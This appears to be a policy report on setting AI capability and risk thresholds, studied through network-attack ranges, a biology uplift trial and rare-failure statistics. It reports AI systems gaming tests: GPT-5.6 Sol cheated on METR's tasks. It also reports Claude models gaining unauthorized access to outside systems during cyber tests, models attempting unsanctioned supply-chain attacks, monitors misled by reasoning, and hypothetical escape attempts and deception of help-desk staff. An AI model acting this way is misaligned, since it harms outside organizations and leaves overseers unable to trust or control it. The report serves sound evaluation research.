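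They suggest deriving capability thresholds partly from risk thresholds. For the pumps, the regulator would first decide how many additional successful attacks a year it could accept, $R$. If programmers make $n$ attempts a year, with a chance of success $p_0$ without Heron and $p_1$ with it, the limit is

$$n\,(p_1 - p_0) \le R$$

Suppose there are two attempts a year, each with a 1% chance of success without Heron, and the regulator would accept one additional success in fifty years, so $R$ is 0.02. The programmer's chance of success with Heron must then be at most 2%. That limit applies to attempts at a real company, but the test measures success in a simulation. If experts think 40% of simulated successes would also work in reality, the limit for the test is 5 successes in 100 attempts, rising to 20 in 100 if they think only 10% would. With twenty attempts a year instead of two, the 40%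 estimate gives a limit of less than 3 in 100.

The derivation shows how much a figure like "5 of 100" depends on guesses about attackers and real networks. Koessler and colleagues think estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to be the sole basis for release decisions. They recommend relying mainly on capability thresholds and using risk thresholds to help set them. Working through the estimate is still useful because a threshold chosen without it could easily be ten times stricter for cyberattacks than for toxins, and nobody would notice.

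Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate people to decide how much risk is acceptable. Even if the limit is set in advance, a company could meet it by underestimating the risk, for example by assuming that very few programmers hold a grudge.

Luck also affects the verdict. If the test allows up to 5 successes in 100 attempts, a model with a true success rate of 5% would fail about 38% of the time, and one with a true rate of 10% would pass about 6% of the time. Allowing only one success would stop the 5% model in about 96% of tests, but it would also stop a model with a true rate of 1% in about a quarter of them. The regulator has to decide which mistake it would rather make, and a developer that runs only ten attempts gives it little evidence either way.

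### A network attack in 32 steps

AISI's simulated company network, The Last Ones, is probably the closest public test to the water-company scenario. It has about 20 machines in four sections. The model starts with access to the network but no passwords, and must complete 32 steps to reach a protected database. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports the first complete attack, in April 2026, by Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer version later succeeded in 6 of 10. By August, four closed models (those people can use only through the developer's own service) had completed the range, the best of them in 7 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, the intervals in the table, calculated by the standard exact method for independent attempts, are wide.

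| Model | Complete attacks | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| **Kimi K3** | 1 of 10 | 0.3–45% |
| **Mythos Preview, first version** | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| **Mythos Preview, newer version** | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| **Best result by August 2026** | 7 of 10 | 35–93% |

Two models that both succeeded 45% of the time would differ by three or more successes in about a quarter of such comparisons. The step from 3 to 6 is therefore, by itself, weak evidence of improvement. AISI has better evidence from a second range, Cooling Tower, which involves industrial control systems and is closer to water pumps. The first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office part of that network, while the newer version completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts. Small differences between reports also need care. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts according to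 The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, but in 3 of 10 according to AISI's account from May.

Counting only complete attacks hides how far each model got. Before April every model scored zero, so a model that always failed at the last step would have scored the same as one that failed at the first. AISI also reports the average number of steps completed, which was 22 for the first version of Mythos Preview and 16 for its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the 32 steps into nine milestones and scores those. A regulator could base a criterion on any of these measures. A limit of 15 steps on average would have given an earlier warning than a limit on complete attacks, because Opus 4.6 already exceeded it. But steps differ in difficulty, and a model that reaches step 16 may never get past it.

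When a model gets stuck, AISI can't tell from its progress alone whether it lacked the hacking skill for that step or lost track of a long plan. The difference matters to the water company, because the programmer could do the planning himself. The range tests a model working alone, but a person and a model together might get further than either would alone.

The range also lacks many of a real company's defenses. Nobody monitors the network, it has no defensive software, and the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms. The designers built in a path to the database, so a solution exists. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access, and that the test can't show whether it could attack well-defended ones.

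An easy range is still useful for clearing a model, because a model that can't get through an undefended network is unlikely to get through a defended one, at least by the same kind of route. Success is more ambiguous. The best models now usually succeed, so the range no longer shows what a regulator most wants to know, which is whether they could get through a defended network. AISI is building ranges with active defenses. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that OpenAI's newer model consistently found and exploited serious flaws in various targets but had no success against fully hardened ones. The verdict on such a model depends on how good the regulator thinks water companies' defenses are.

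### A laboratory trial with 153 beginners

Computer attacks are easy to simulate because real ones also happen on computers. In biology, the bottleneck may be manual skill. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) therefore tested 153 people with little relevant experience in a laboratory. They randomly assigned them to a group that could use the leading models of mid-2025 or a group that had only the internet. Both groups attempted a set of tasks that together represented a longer piece of potentially dangerous work. The team registered its plan in advance, and independent judges decided who had succeeded.

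Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, which was the main measure, compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). The trial gave no sign that the models helped beginners finish the work, but with so few successes it couldn't have detected a moderate effect. A rough 95% interval for the difference runs from 9 percentage points worse with the models to 6 points better, which would nearly double the success rate. About 14 people with models would have had to succeed, almost three times as many as without, for the usual test to find a significant difference.

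The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks, though not by enough to rule out chance on any of them. In a later analysis that combined the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models made a beginner about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models could have made success about a quarter less likely or more than two and a half times as likely. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing the data, so its result is only tentative. If the regulator had forbidden any model that more than doubled a beginner's chance of success, the best estimate would be under the limit, but the interval extends above it, so this analysis couldn't establish whether the models complied.

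A written test would have produced a more alarming result. CSIS cites a study in which people without expertise had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory protocol if they used a frontier model as well as the internet. If 10% succeeded without the model, those odds would mean about 34% succeeded with it, which is less than a 4.7-fold increase but still a large one. The two findings are compatible, because a beginner can have a good protocol and still ruin the experiment. But a regulator that chose protocol-writing as its proxy task would have concluded that the models of 2025 gave beginners a great deal of dangerous help, when a laboratory test would have shown little evidence of it.

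The trial ran in the summer of 2025 and was published the following February, when the models it tested were no longer the newest. Nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with the models of 2026. In August 2026, researchers used specialized AI models to design viruses that infect bacteria, made nearly 300 of them and got 16 that worked. That took skilled people, a great deal of screening and a well-equipped laboratory, so it is evidence about what AI adds for professionals. The trial of 153 beginners did not measure that, so a regulator worried about a disgruntled chemist would need a different trial.

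### Three scores for one model

The scoring rule can decide the result even when the tasks, the model and the attempts are fixed. In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks (METR, 2026). METR summarizes such tests as a 50% time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Sol cheated by breaking the rules or exploiting loopholes in the tasks, and did so more often than any other public model METR had tested this way.

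R&D World gives the three results that METR got from the same runs:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| **Count as failure, METR's usual rule** | 11.3 hours |
| **Discard the attempt** | 71 hours (95% interval 13 to 11,400) |
| **Count as success** | More than 270 hours |

If a regulator had set a limit of 40 hours, a working week, Sol would have passed under METR's usual rule and failed under the other two. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that discarding the attempts in which Sol cheated removed data from some of the most informative tasks, which is why the interval extends to more than five years of full-time work. The test also had few long tasks to begin with. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that only 5 of the 228 take a person 16 hours or longer.

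METR said that none of the three figures was a robust measurement, but it used other evidence to judge that Sol was not far above the best existing models. Earlier, METR had estimated a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes, and called the model a low-risk improvement for the threats it was considering. That estimate was usable because the verdict would have been much the same anywhere in the range.

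METR's usual rule makes sense for measuring ordinary software skill, since a model that copies the answer hasn't shown that it can do the job. Under a capability limit, however, the rule makes a model look less capable the more it cheats, so cheating helps it pass. In a test of hacking, finding a way around the intended route may also be the ability the regulator fears.

The rule for the pump test should therefore distinguish between kinds of cheating before the test begins. If Heron reaches the pumps through a flaw that the designers overlooked but real networks also have, the attempt should count as a success. If it changes the simulator's score file, the attempt doesn't show that it can reach the pumps, but the regulator should still want to know about it as possible evidence of loss of control. The testers could then fix the loophole and run the task again. They should also keep full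 records of each attempt so that anyone who disagrees with the scoring can rescore it. Publication also needs some protection, because METR had to get its post on Sol approved by OpenAI's communications and legal staff, and a company might not always approve an embarrassing result.

### Stating the assumptions

All these tests depend on assumptions that the score doesn't show. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, argue that regulators should make developers publish those assumptions and defend them. For a model that already exists, they list three:

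- The evaluators have considered all the relevant ways the model could cause harm.
- A model that fails the proxy tasks couldn't do the dangerous ones.
- The evaluators have brought out the model's abilities adequately.

In the pump scenario, the proxy assumption is that Heron can't shut down a real water company if it can't get through the simulated one. This would be false if the real company's help desk gave out too much information. The elicitation assumption fails if Heron needs more tokens than the test allowed or deliberately underperforms.

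Developers also use tests of current models to decide whether it is safe to train the next one, which requires further assumptions. They look for a simpler ability that they expect to appear before a dangerous one. Barnett and Thiergart point out that the simpler ability must be necessary for the dangerous one, and that the gap between the two must be long enough for someone to notice and stop training. The developer's proxy tasks and elicitation must also work for the simpler ability, and the developer must foresee new threats, track everything that makes models more capable, and forecast accurately from all this. A developer that tests Heron before training its successor might find that Heron can't cross between networks, then discover that the successor learned both to cross between them and to stop the pumps in a single training run.

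Barnett and Thiergart want outside experts to review the justifications, with details withheld where publishing them would help attackers. They suggest that regulation could require a developer to halt development, and some kinds of deployment, if the tests show unacceptable danger or the justifications are missing or inadequate. For high-risk systems, the assumptions would have to hold "with very high probability".

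They say many of the assumptions can't be justified well at present. They think some may be defensible for misuse, where evaluators only have to understand the possible attacks as well as the attackers do. For systems acting on their own, they don't see how to justify the assumptions about proxy tasks and full elicitation, because an AI might find routes that no human would think of.

Few evaluations could meet such a standard. The 32-step range and the biology trial are among the better tests available, and neither could support a claim to have covered every relevant threat. If applied strictly, the proposal would effectively halt high-risk systems, whatever the test results. Someone who thinks developers should prove safety before they proceed may welcome that, but a legislature should debate it openly as a halt rather than adopt it as a rule about paperwork. The sanction could also discourage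 developers from making honest declarations. A developer that admitted it didn't know whether it had elicited Heron's full ability might have to stop work, while a more confident rival could continue until a reviewer caught it.

The duty to declare could carry a milder consequence that only limits what the developer may conclude. Barnett and Thiergart say that nobody should infer anything about a model's capabilities beyond the specific tests without justified assumptions. Heron's developer could then report that Heron reached the pumps in 2 of 100 attempts, on an undefended network without a help desk, with 100 million tokens for each attempt. It couldn't write "unable to attack water companies" in the summary, and the regulator would have to decide about the release knowing that nobody had tested Heron on a network with a help desk.

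## Judging hazards that have rarely or never been observed

If Heron reaches the simulated pumps in 2 of 100 attempts, the regulator can estimate a success rate of about 2%. A count of zero is harder to interpret. Suppose testers give Heron 3,000 office jobs as a software agent, and it never tries to copy itself to an outside server. If its true rate is one attempt per million jobs, a test of this size had a 99.7% chance of recording none. If customers then gave Heron ten million jobs, it would be expected to make about ten attempts.

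Hazards that have rarely or never been observed are a problem for all widely used language models. According to *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026), people use these models so much that events nobody saw during development are likely to become prominent after release.

### What a clean record proves

Let $p$ be the share of jobs in which Heron fails. If the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in $n$ runs is $(1-p)^n$. The highest failure rate that still fits a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

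$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation holds for large $n$, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the failure rate were any higher, the test would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

| Runs without a failure | Highest rate that fits, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| **10** | 26% |
| **100** | 3% |
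| **300** | 1% |
| **3,000** | 0.1% |
| **3,000,000** | One in a million |

The last row is impractical for long tasks. AISI's longest simulated network attacks cost about $85 each, so three million of them would cost about $255 million. Even with no failures, those runs would only show that the rate was below one in a million. To estimate a rate of one in a million to within about a third, testers would need roughly ten failures, and so about ten million runs.

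When two models both have clean records, those records also can't show which is safer. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes tests in which 2,000 runs per model typically produced no failures. The researchers couldn't tell from these runs whether further training on secure examples had made failures rarer. If Heron and a rival both had clean records after 2,000 runs, one might still fail once in 10,000 jobs and the other once in 10 million.

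A regulator that passes only models with no failures in testing demands a much safer model than its stated limit suggests. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) gives the exact number of runs for such a test, which is 299 for a limit of 1%. A model that fails in 0.5% of runs, half the limit, would get through 299 runs without a failure only 22% of the time. To pass 95% of the time, a model would have to fail no more than about once in 5,800 runs. The regulator could run a longer test and allow a few failures, but that costs more.

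### When the runs mislead

The formula assumes independent runs. Suppose the 300 runs are 30 jobs repeated ten times each. If the outcome depends entirely on the job, the testers have only 30 independent observations, and the limit rises from 1% to 9.5%. The correct limit will usually lie between those figures, so a report should give the number of different jobs as well as the number of runs.

The limit also applies only to the kind of job that the testers tried. Suppose they tested Heron only on ordinary office work, but in 5% of real jobs it learns that somebody plans to switch it off, and it tries to escape in a tenth of those. It would make 50,000 attempts in ten million jobs, and no amount of testing on ordinary office work would reveal the problem. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, likewise warned that the inputs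 in real use may differ substantially from those in red-teaming, and so may the model's behavior.

Misuse makes this worse, because attackers choose their inputs. Suppose one strange wording always gets the toxin recipe out of Heron, but only one user in a million would type it by chance. A test with randomly chosen requests would give a reassuring result. But an attacker who searches for that wording has to find it only once, and can then post it online. The 3/n rule therefore suits accidents much better than misuse.

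### Estimating rare failures with fewer runs

Researchers are developing ways to estimate tiny failure rates without millions of runs. One is to test the cases where failures are most likely, then correct the estimate for that selection. Suppose all of Heron's failures occur in a thousandth of its jobs, and it fails in a thousandth of those. Its overall failure rate is one in a million, but testers can estimate it with thousands of runs on those jobs. They must first find the jobs, however. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) uses a search method that gradually concentrates on the problems a model gets wrong. The method is meant to measure failure rates as low as one in 100,000 on tests that models almost always pass.

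Another method breaks the rare event into stages. If a model has a one-in-ten chance of passing each of six warning levels, given that it has passed the one before, its chance of passing all six is one in a million. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) estimates small probabilities this way. It also proposes a scoring rule that can penalize underestimates more heavily than overestimates, which would suit a safety regulator.

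In the ALE method, researchers deliberately make the failure more common. They reverse the change that further training made to the model's output probabilities, count the failures that now appear, and use that count to estimate the failure rate in the original model. They must measure before failures become so common that the relationship used for this estimate no longer holds.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) instead extrapolates from a small set of queries. It estimates how likely each query is to produce the bad behavior, then uses the most dangerous ones to forecast what will happen with far more queries. The forecast depends on the test queries resembling real ones, so the paper suggests taking them from past use or a small trial release.

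These methods could greatly reduce the resources some tests require, but they all work only when testers can recognize a failure in the model's output. They would be good for measuring how often Heron writes insecure code, but they can't estimate how often someone will use that code to cut off a city's water.

### From a test result to harm

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, adapt the kind of analysis that nuclear engineers use. They split complex scenarios into parts that assessors can estimate separately. For misuse, a simple version has three parts:

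$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{capability}) \times P(\text{misuse, given capability}) \times P(\text{harm, given misuse})$$

In an example with invented numbers, experts estimate an 80% chance that Heron can get an insider to the pumps, a 0.1% to 10% chance that someone tries this within a year, and a 1% to 10% chance that such an attempt would cause serious harm.

| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
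| **Capability exists** | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| **Someone misuses it** | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| **Misuse causes harm** | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| **Product** | 0.000008 (1 in 125,000) | 0.008 (1 in 125) |

The high end of the product's range is 1,000 times the low end, and better tests of Heron would hardly narrow that range. If they raised the first figure from 80% to 100%, both ends would rise by a quarter. The other two figures depend on how many people hold grudges against water companies and how quickly engineers can restart a pump.

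Multiplying the two low estimates together and the two high estimates together may exaggerate the uncertainty. If each range covers 90% of the experts' uncertainty and their errors are independent, the 90% range for the product spans a factor of about 170. But an expert who overestimates the number of attackers may also overestimate their skill, in which case the factor is closer to 1,000.

Given this uncertainty, Wisakanto and colleagues recommend broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, instead of precise probabilities. They also want assessors to record the evidence and assumptions behind each estimate. A band can be enough to make a decision. If the regulator accepts a 1-in-100 chance of harm per year, Heron is acceptable across the whole range above. If it accepts only 1 in 10,000, it can't tell whether Heron is acceptable, and it should start by narrowing the widest estimate, the chance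 that someone tries.

Nuclear engineers have an easier job because they can combine the known failure rates of pumps and valves. Wisakanto and colleagues explain that a modern AI model doesn't divide cleanly into parts with known failure rates, and that it may fail in ways nobody included in the analysis. They also expect that testers will often fail to bring out a model's full ability. The experts' 80% could therefore be too low, and a figure near zero would be hard to defend.

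### Crash tests without the physics

*Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) goes further and argues that regulators shouldn't rely on benchmark scores at all. Its main comparison is with cars. If a car withstands a crash at 100 km/h, engineers expect it to withstand the same crash at lower speeds, because they understand how speed, acceleration and construction affect the result. Nobody has a similar theory of which features of a request determine an AI model's answer, so a good score on the tested requests doesn't guarantee good answers to other requests.

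To show how fragile safety benchmark scores are, researchers took 160 harmful requests from an existing benchmark and gave each one 20 different wordings or formats without changing what it asked for. They put these to 11 models, and another model judged whether each of the 35,200 answers was a proper refusal. The refusal score varied between versions by at least 5 percentage points for most models, and by as much as 20 for Mixtral 8x7B. Sometimes changing a request from lower to upper case was enough to get dangerous instructions from a model that had refused before.

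The wording clearly affected the results. When the researchers compared the wordings in pairs, a median of 11 out of 45 pairs differed significantly, and chance alone would produce only about two.

This is good evidence against treating a refusal score as exact, but scores are still useful for distinguishing a model that refuses 85% to 90% of harmful requests from one that refuses 40% to 45%. The models were also fairly small, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and the experiment measured their willingness to help rather than their ability. The result is more serious for rare hazards, because if changing the format can move the failure rate by 5 percentage points, a test with one format can't support a claimed failure rate of one in a million.

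A regulator could reply that tests can still rule out some scenarios, since a model that fails on an undefended network will probably fail on a defended one too. Some evidence for this comes from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. Models rarely solve a hard puzzle without also solving the easier ones.

But this is an observed pattern, and no theory explains when it will fail. It also applies only to abilities that testers can rank by difficulty. The reply is strongest when a model fails by a wide margin at something an attack requires. It therefore becomes less useful as models improve.

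Stanovsky and colleagues propose regulating uses instead. High-risk uses, such as medical diagnosis, would require a human in charge and audits of real results, while lower-risk uses would require warnings for users. This makes sense for a hospital, which a regulator can inspect, but it offers little protection against the programmer at the water company, who won't register his use of Heron and is himself the human in charge.

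### Asking experts what a score means

If no theory connects a test score to real harm, a regulator can ask experts to estimate the connection. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, tried this for one step of a cyberattack. In their scenario, a criminal group has tricked its way into a large American company and must then develop and install malware that works there. Professional forecasters had estimated that, without AI, the group would have a 25% chance of succeeding at this step.

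The researchers chose five Cybench puzzles that had taken the fastest human teams from 7 minutes to five and a half hours to solve. They asked cybersecurity experts how likely the group would be to succeed if a given puzzle was the hardest that its AI model could solve. The experts had 15 minutes for each puzzle, including a discussion and a chance to revise their estimates.

With the models of that time, such as OpenAI's o1, the experts put the chance of success at 30–35%. With a model that could solve all the puzzles, they put it at 40–65%. The range is wide mainly because the experts had worked in two groups, which reached different conclusions:

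- **Group A** thought that many criminals lack technical skill, so a model that could solve hard puzzles would help them a great deal.
- **Group B** thought that each puzzle isolates one problem, whereas real malware has to deal with many connected ones. In its view, a puzzle-solving model would help only a little.

For the fourth puzzle, Group A's final estimates were 55%, 60% and 60%, and Group B's were both 33%. The experts within each group agreed so closely that it is better to treat their estimates as two opinions than as five. A regulator that had convened only one group would have got a narrow range and might have mistaken it for certainty.

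The study was also small. Of the 20 experts invited, seven answered every question, and the researchers excluded two of those for misunderstanding the question. The experts saw the puzzles in order of difficulty, and some felt this pushed them to raise their estimate each time. They also wanted to know how good the company's defenses were and how long the criminals had, which the scenario didn't specify.

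Murray and colleagues call the distance between a test result and its real-world meaning the inference gap, and conclude that more puzzles of the same kind won't close it. They recommend tests closer to the real task, such as uplift studies, and research into why experts disagree. Researchers could test Group B's doubts with an uplift study that checks whether people with a puzzle-solving model complete a messy attack, just as the biology trial tested beginners in a laboratory.

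In their later study of nine attack scenarios, Murray and colleagues asked experts for a best guess and a confidence interval for each estimate, and spread the work over a longer period. A scenario with 30 uncertain quantities and five levels of AI capability requires 150 estimates from each expert, who then makes each estimate again after discussion.

### Updating the estimate

In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) object to how companies use such evidence. Most company thresholds classify a model as either dangerous or safe, and many define the boundary with words like "meaningful" or "significant". Jackson, Raman and colleagues propose a **Bayesian network**, a diagram of connected uncertain facts in which new evidence about one changes the probabilities of the others.

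A small network for Heron could connect three things: whether it can cross from the office network to the pump network in a real company, whether it does so in a simulation, and whether an attack on the pumps succeeds. Suppose experts begin with these invented numbers:

- There is a 20% chance that Heron can cross a real network.
- If it can, it will pass the simulated test 90% of the time. If it can't, it will still pass 30% of the time, because the simulation is easier.
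- An attack succeeds 20% of the time if Heron can cross a real network and 1% of the time if it can't.

The network then gives these estimates:

| | Heron can cross a real network | An attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| **Before the test** | 20% | 4.8% |
| **Heron passes the test** | 43% | 9.1% |
| **Heron fails the test** | 3% | 1.7% |

A pass roughly doubles the estimated danger, but it is still more likely than not that Heron can't cross a real network. If the experts later decide that even a weak model would pass the simulation 60% of the time, the 9.1% falls to 6.2%. They can also add new facts, such as a real attack or better defenses, without starting again.

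The network can combine expert opinion with data by treating an opinion as a number of imaginary trials. An expert's estimate of 20%, given a weight of ten trials, counts as 2 successes in 10. If Heron then succeeds in 8 of 10 actual trials, the combined estimate is 50%. But if the expert is very confident and the estimate gets a weight of 100, the same results raise it only to about 25%, so an overconfident expert can outweigh the evidence.

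The regulator still needs a cutoff, and a developer that fails to meet it can challenge every number in the network.

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that simple networks leave out partial successes, that security companies may exaggerate threats in their reports to increase sales, and that there are no objective data on intolerable risks to check a network against. They suggest several checks, including whether a network predicts new incidents. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used AI to carry out 80–90% of the tactical work in a spying campaign. Researchers could build a network using only what people knew in January 2025 and see how likely it makes such a campaign. They would have to avoid adjusting the network to fit the known outcome, and one incident couldn't show whether 10% or 40% had been the right estimate.

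### Imagining the catastrophe first

Experts can estimate the likelihood of a scenario only after someone has thought of it. Carpenter and colleagues worry about the tendency to believe that nothing worse can happen than what has already happened, which they call the Lucretius problem, following the writer Nassim Taleb. To counter it, they propose **dark speculation**, in which one group writes detailed catastrophe scenarios and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimates how likely each one is and how much damage it would do. The Treasury's car-bomb exercise in Atlanta inspired the idea.

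In each round, an agency writes one scenario and sends it to the underwriters. While they work on it, they also update their estimates for events that have happened. The agency adds the two sets of estimates together, publishes the result and writes another scenario. Each round is supposed to result in the assessment of one danger that nobody had imagined before.

The underlying loss model comes from insurance. Total losses over a period $t$ are

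$$X(t) = \sum_{i=1}^{N(t)} Z_i$$

where $N(t)$ is the number of catastrophes and $Z_i$ is the loss from each one. The expected yearly loss is the number of catastrophes per year, $\lambda$, multiplied by the average loss, $\xi$.

Suppose two attacks on water companies in the past 20 years cost $50 million and $150 million. Based on that record, the expected loss is $10 million a year (0.1 attacks a year at an average of $100 million each). The agency then describes an AI-assisted attack that stops the pumps in ten cities at once. The underwriters expect such an attack once in 200 years, with a loss of $20 billion. That adds $100 million a year, bringing the total expected loss to $110 million a year.

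An analyst who relied on history alone would miss most of this. Carpenter and colleagues let $\pi$ stand for the share of the imagined risk that such an analyst takes into account anyway, perhaps from reading the news. The analyst's estimate is then too low by

$$(1-\pi)\,\lambda\,\xi$$

If $\pi$ is 0.2, the analyst counts $20 million of the additional $100 million and arrives at a total of $30 million, which is $80 million too low.

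History is even less helpful if an attack has never happened, because the formula gives a rate of zero and there are no losses to average. But 20 years without an attack are compatible with a rate of up to about 15% a year, by the same reasoning as for Heron's clean record. That figure assumes the rate stayed constant throughout, and AI may well have raised it.

But the shortfall is $80 million only if the underwriters are right. If the true rate were once in 2,000 years, the attack on ten cities would add only $10 million a year, and the correct total would be $20 million. An analyst who ignored the scenario completely would be off by $10 million, and the underwriters by $90 million. It follows from the formula that leaving out a danger lowers the estimate, but not that including it makes the estimate more accurate.

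Carpenter and colleagues note that there is "no reality check" on losses from a catastrophe that never occurred, and they extend the model to allow for mistakes in the loss estimates. But they assume that these mistakes average out to zero. Nobody knows whether this is true when underwriters estimate losses from AI catastrophes.

Separating the writers from the underwriters is meant to prevent exaggeration. The writers can imagine something terrible because the underwriters can reply that it will almost certainly never happen. A person who did both jobs might find it harder to dismiss a story they had spent a month making convincing. The separation won't help if both groups share the same fears. Carpenter and colleagues show how, in that case, one alarmed estimate could lead a regulator to block a model without good reason.

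Adding details to a scenario makes it easier to picture but less likely. An attack on ten named cities on a Tuesday in March is far less likely than an attack on any ten cities at any time. If the underwriters estimate the probability of the exact scenario, their answer will be close to zero. If they estimate the probability of anything similar, and the agency then sends them a scenario about ten other cities, they may count the same danger twice. The agency should therefore specify which events count as the same catastrophe before asking for a probability.

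Real catastrophes may also come in clusters, for example after criminals discover a new method, but in the model each one is independent of the last. A story can still be useful when its probability is wrong. If the attack on ten cities works only because all ten use the same remote-control software, someone can fix the software without first deciding whether the attack would happen once in 200 years or once in 2,000.

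### Nothing to check the estimates against

Weather forecasters can check their calibration by seeing whether it rains on about 30% of the days for which they predict a 30% chance of rain. An underwriter who expects a catastrophe once in 1,000 years would have to wait many centuries to check that estimate.

Estimates of rare events can be tested sooner together than one at a time. Suppose underwriters have assessed 500 separate catastrophes at 1 in 1,000 a year each. If the estimates are right, one of the 500 should happen about every two years, and there is only a 5% chance of six years without any. Six such years would therefore suggest that the estimates are probably too high on average, but not which ones are wrong. They would also be much weaker evidence if many of the catastrophes depended on a common cause, such as a flaw in one widely used model.

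The regulator can also ask experts about events that will happen soon. Before testers run Heron on a new simulated network with active defenses, each expert could estimate how often it will reach the pumps. Within weeks, the regulator would have the results and could give more weight to the experts who came closest. But predicting what Heron does in a simulation is different from predicting what criminals will do with it, so the regulator should also ask the experts to forecast real attacks that are common enough to be counted, such as next year's ransomware cases at water companies.

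## Open-ended testing for dangers nobody listed

The outside testers who caught Heron talking help-desk staff into resetting passwords had no list of dangers to check. Such a search has no fixed content, but a regulator can write much of its procedure into a rule.

### Six weeks with Heron

Suppose the team has eight members: three security researchers, two biologists, a software engineer, a former fraud investigator and someone who ran a help desk for ten years. The developer gives them a version of Heron that doesn't refuse requests, access to its written reasoning, and the tools that customers will be able to connect to it. It also shares its own test results so that the team doesn't spend a week repeating those tests. The team gets the release version too, so they can check whether its safeguards stop whatever they find.

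For the first two weeks, the testers try many things briefly. For each one, they log what they asked for, which version and tools they used, what happened and why they moved on. They make sixty entries on chemistry and find nothing worth pursuing. Then a security researcher sets Heron to work on a mock company network, where it loses access to an account and writes to the help desk. The colleague playing the help desk resets the password before she realizes what she has done.

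This is only a lead, since Heron may have been lucky or the colleague careless. The team repeats the exchange with other people at the help desk and changes one condition at a time, for example by requiring staff to phone the account's owner before resetting anything. It can't follow every lead, so it starts with those where the potential harm is greatest and logs the others as open.

Anthropic used a similar technique after it discovered that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to outside organizations' systems during cyber tests. Its researchers re-ran the models from chosen points in the record, sometimes after editing the evidence the models saw. One model had stopped its attack after identifying the target as real, but it kept attacking in most of the re-runs. The original record alone would have made the model look more cautious than it was.

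The agents also work overnight and produce far more text than eight people can read, so software has to read it first. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts (full records of runs) and found three break-ins. The search had missed a set of transcripts, which turned up in August and contained a fourth. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. The scan flagged 9.2 million, about 2%. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

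Testers can check such a scan by reading a random sample of the transcripts it didn't flag. If they read 300 and find nothing, the 3/*n* rule for clean records implies that missed cases make up no more than about 1% of the unflagged transcripts. If there are 472 million of those, the scan could still have missed as many as 4.7 million cases. Finding nothing in a sample of this size therefore doesn't confirm that a filter is good, though the sample can expose a very bad one.

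A model's written reasoning can also mislead the software reader. Anthropic tested new monitors that examine this reasoning and found that they would have missed the most worrying of the four incidents, because the reasoning led them to treat the whole environment as simulated. Heron's testers should therefore list beforehand which systems Heron may touch and check its actions against that list, whatever reasons it gives. Someone should also watch the runs live. AISI is now building monitoring that can block an agent's out-of-scope actions as they happen, and it no longer gives agents internet access without a justification.

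By the fifth week, the testers know enough to turn the help-desk finding into a repeatable test. They write 100 variations with different companies, staff and rules for resetting passwords. They use 10 to fix the scoring and keep the other 90 for the measurement, so that they don't measure Heron on the cases they used to adjust the scoring. They score how far Heron goes, from asking for the reset, to lying about who it is, to using the account. They also run the test on older models to see whether the behavior is new.

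AISI did much the same after one of its own tests went wrong in July 2026. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026) reports that its researchers used some scenarios for early testing and measured the model on the remaining 90. Most of these scenarios start partway through a long task, with a summary of the work so far, so testers don't have to run the whole task each time. According to *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), models typically move through five stages in this evaluation, from investigating an outside party to trying to deliver malicious code to it. Scoring by stage lets testers see a model getting closer to an attack before it completes one.

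### People, agents and automated auditors

A team can search by hand, give agents a broad goal to pursue, or have one AI model question another. Each method finds different things, so Heron's testers would probably want to use all three.

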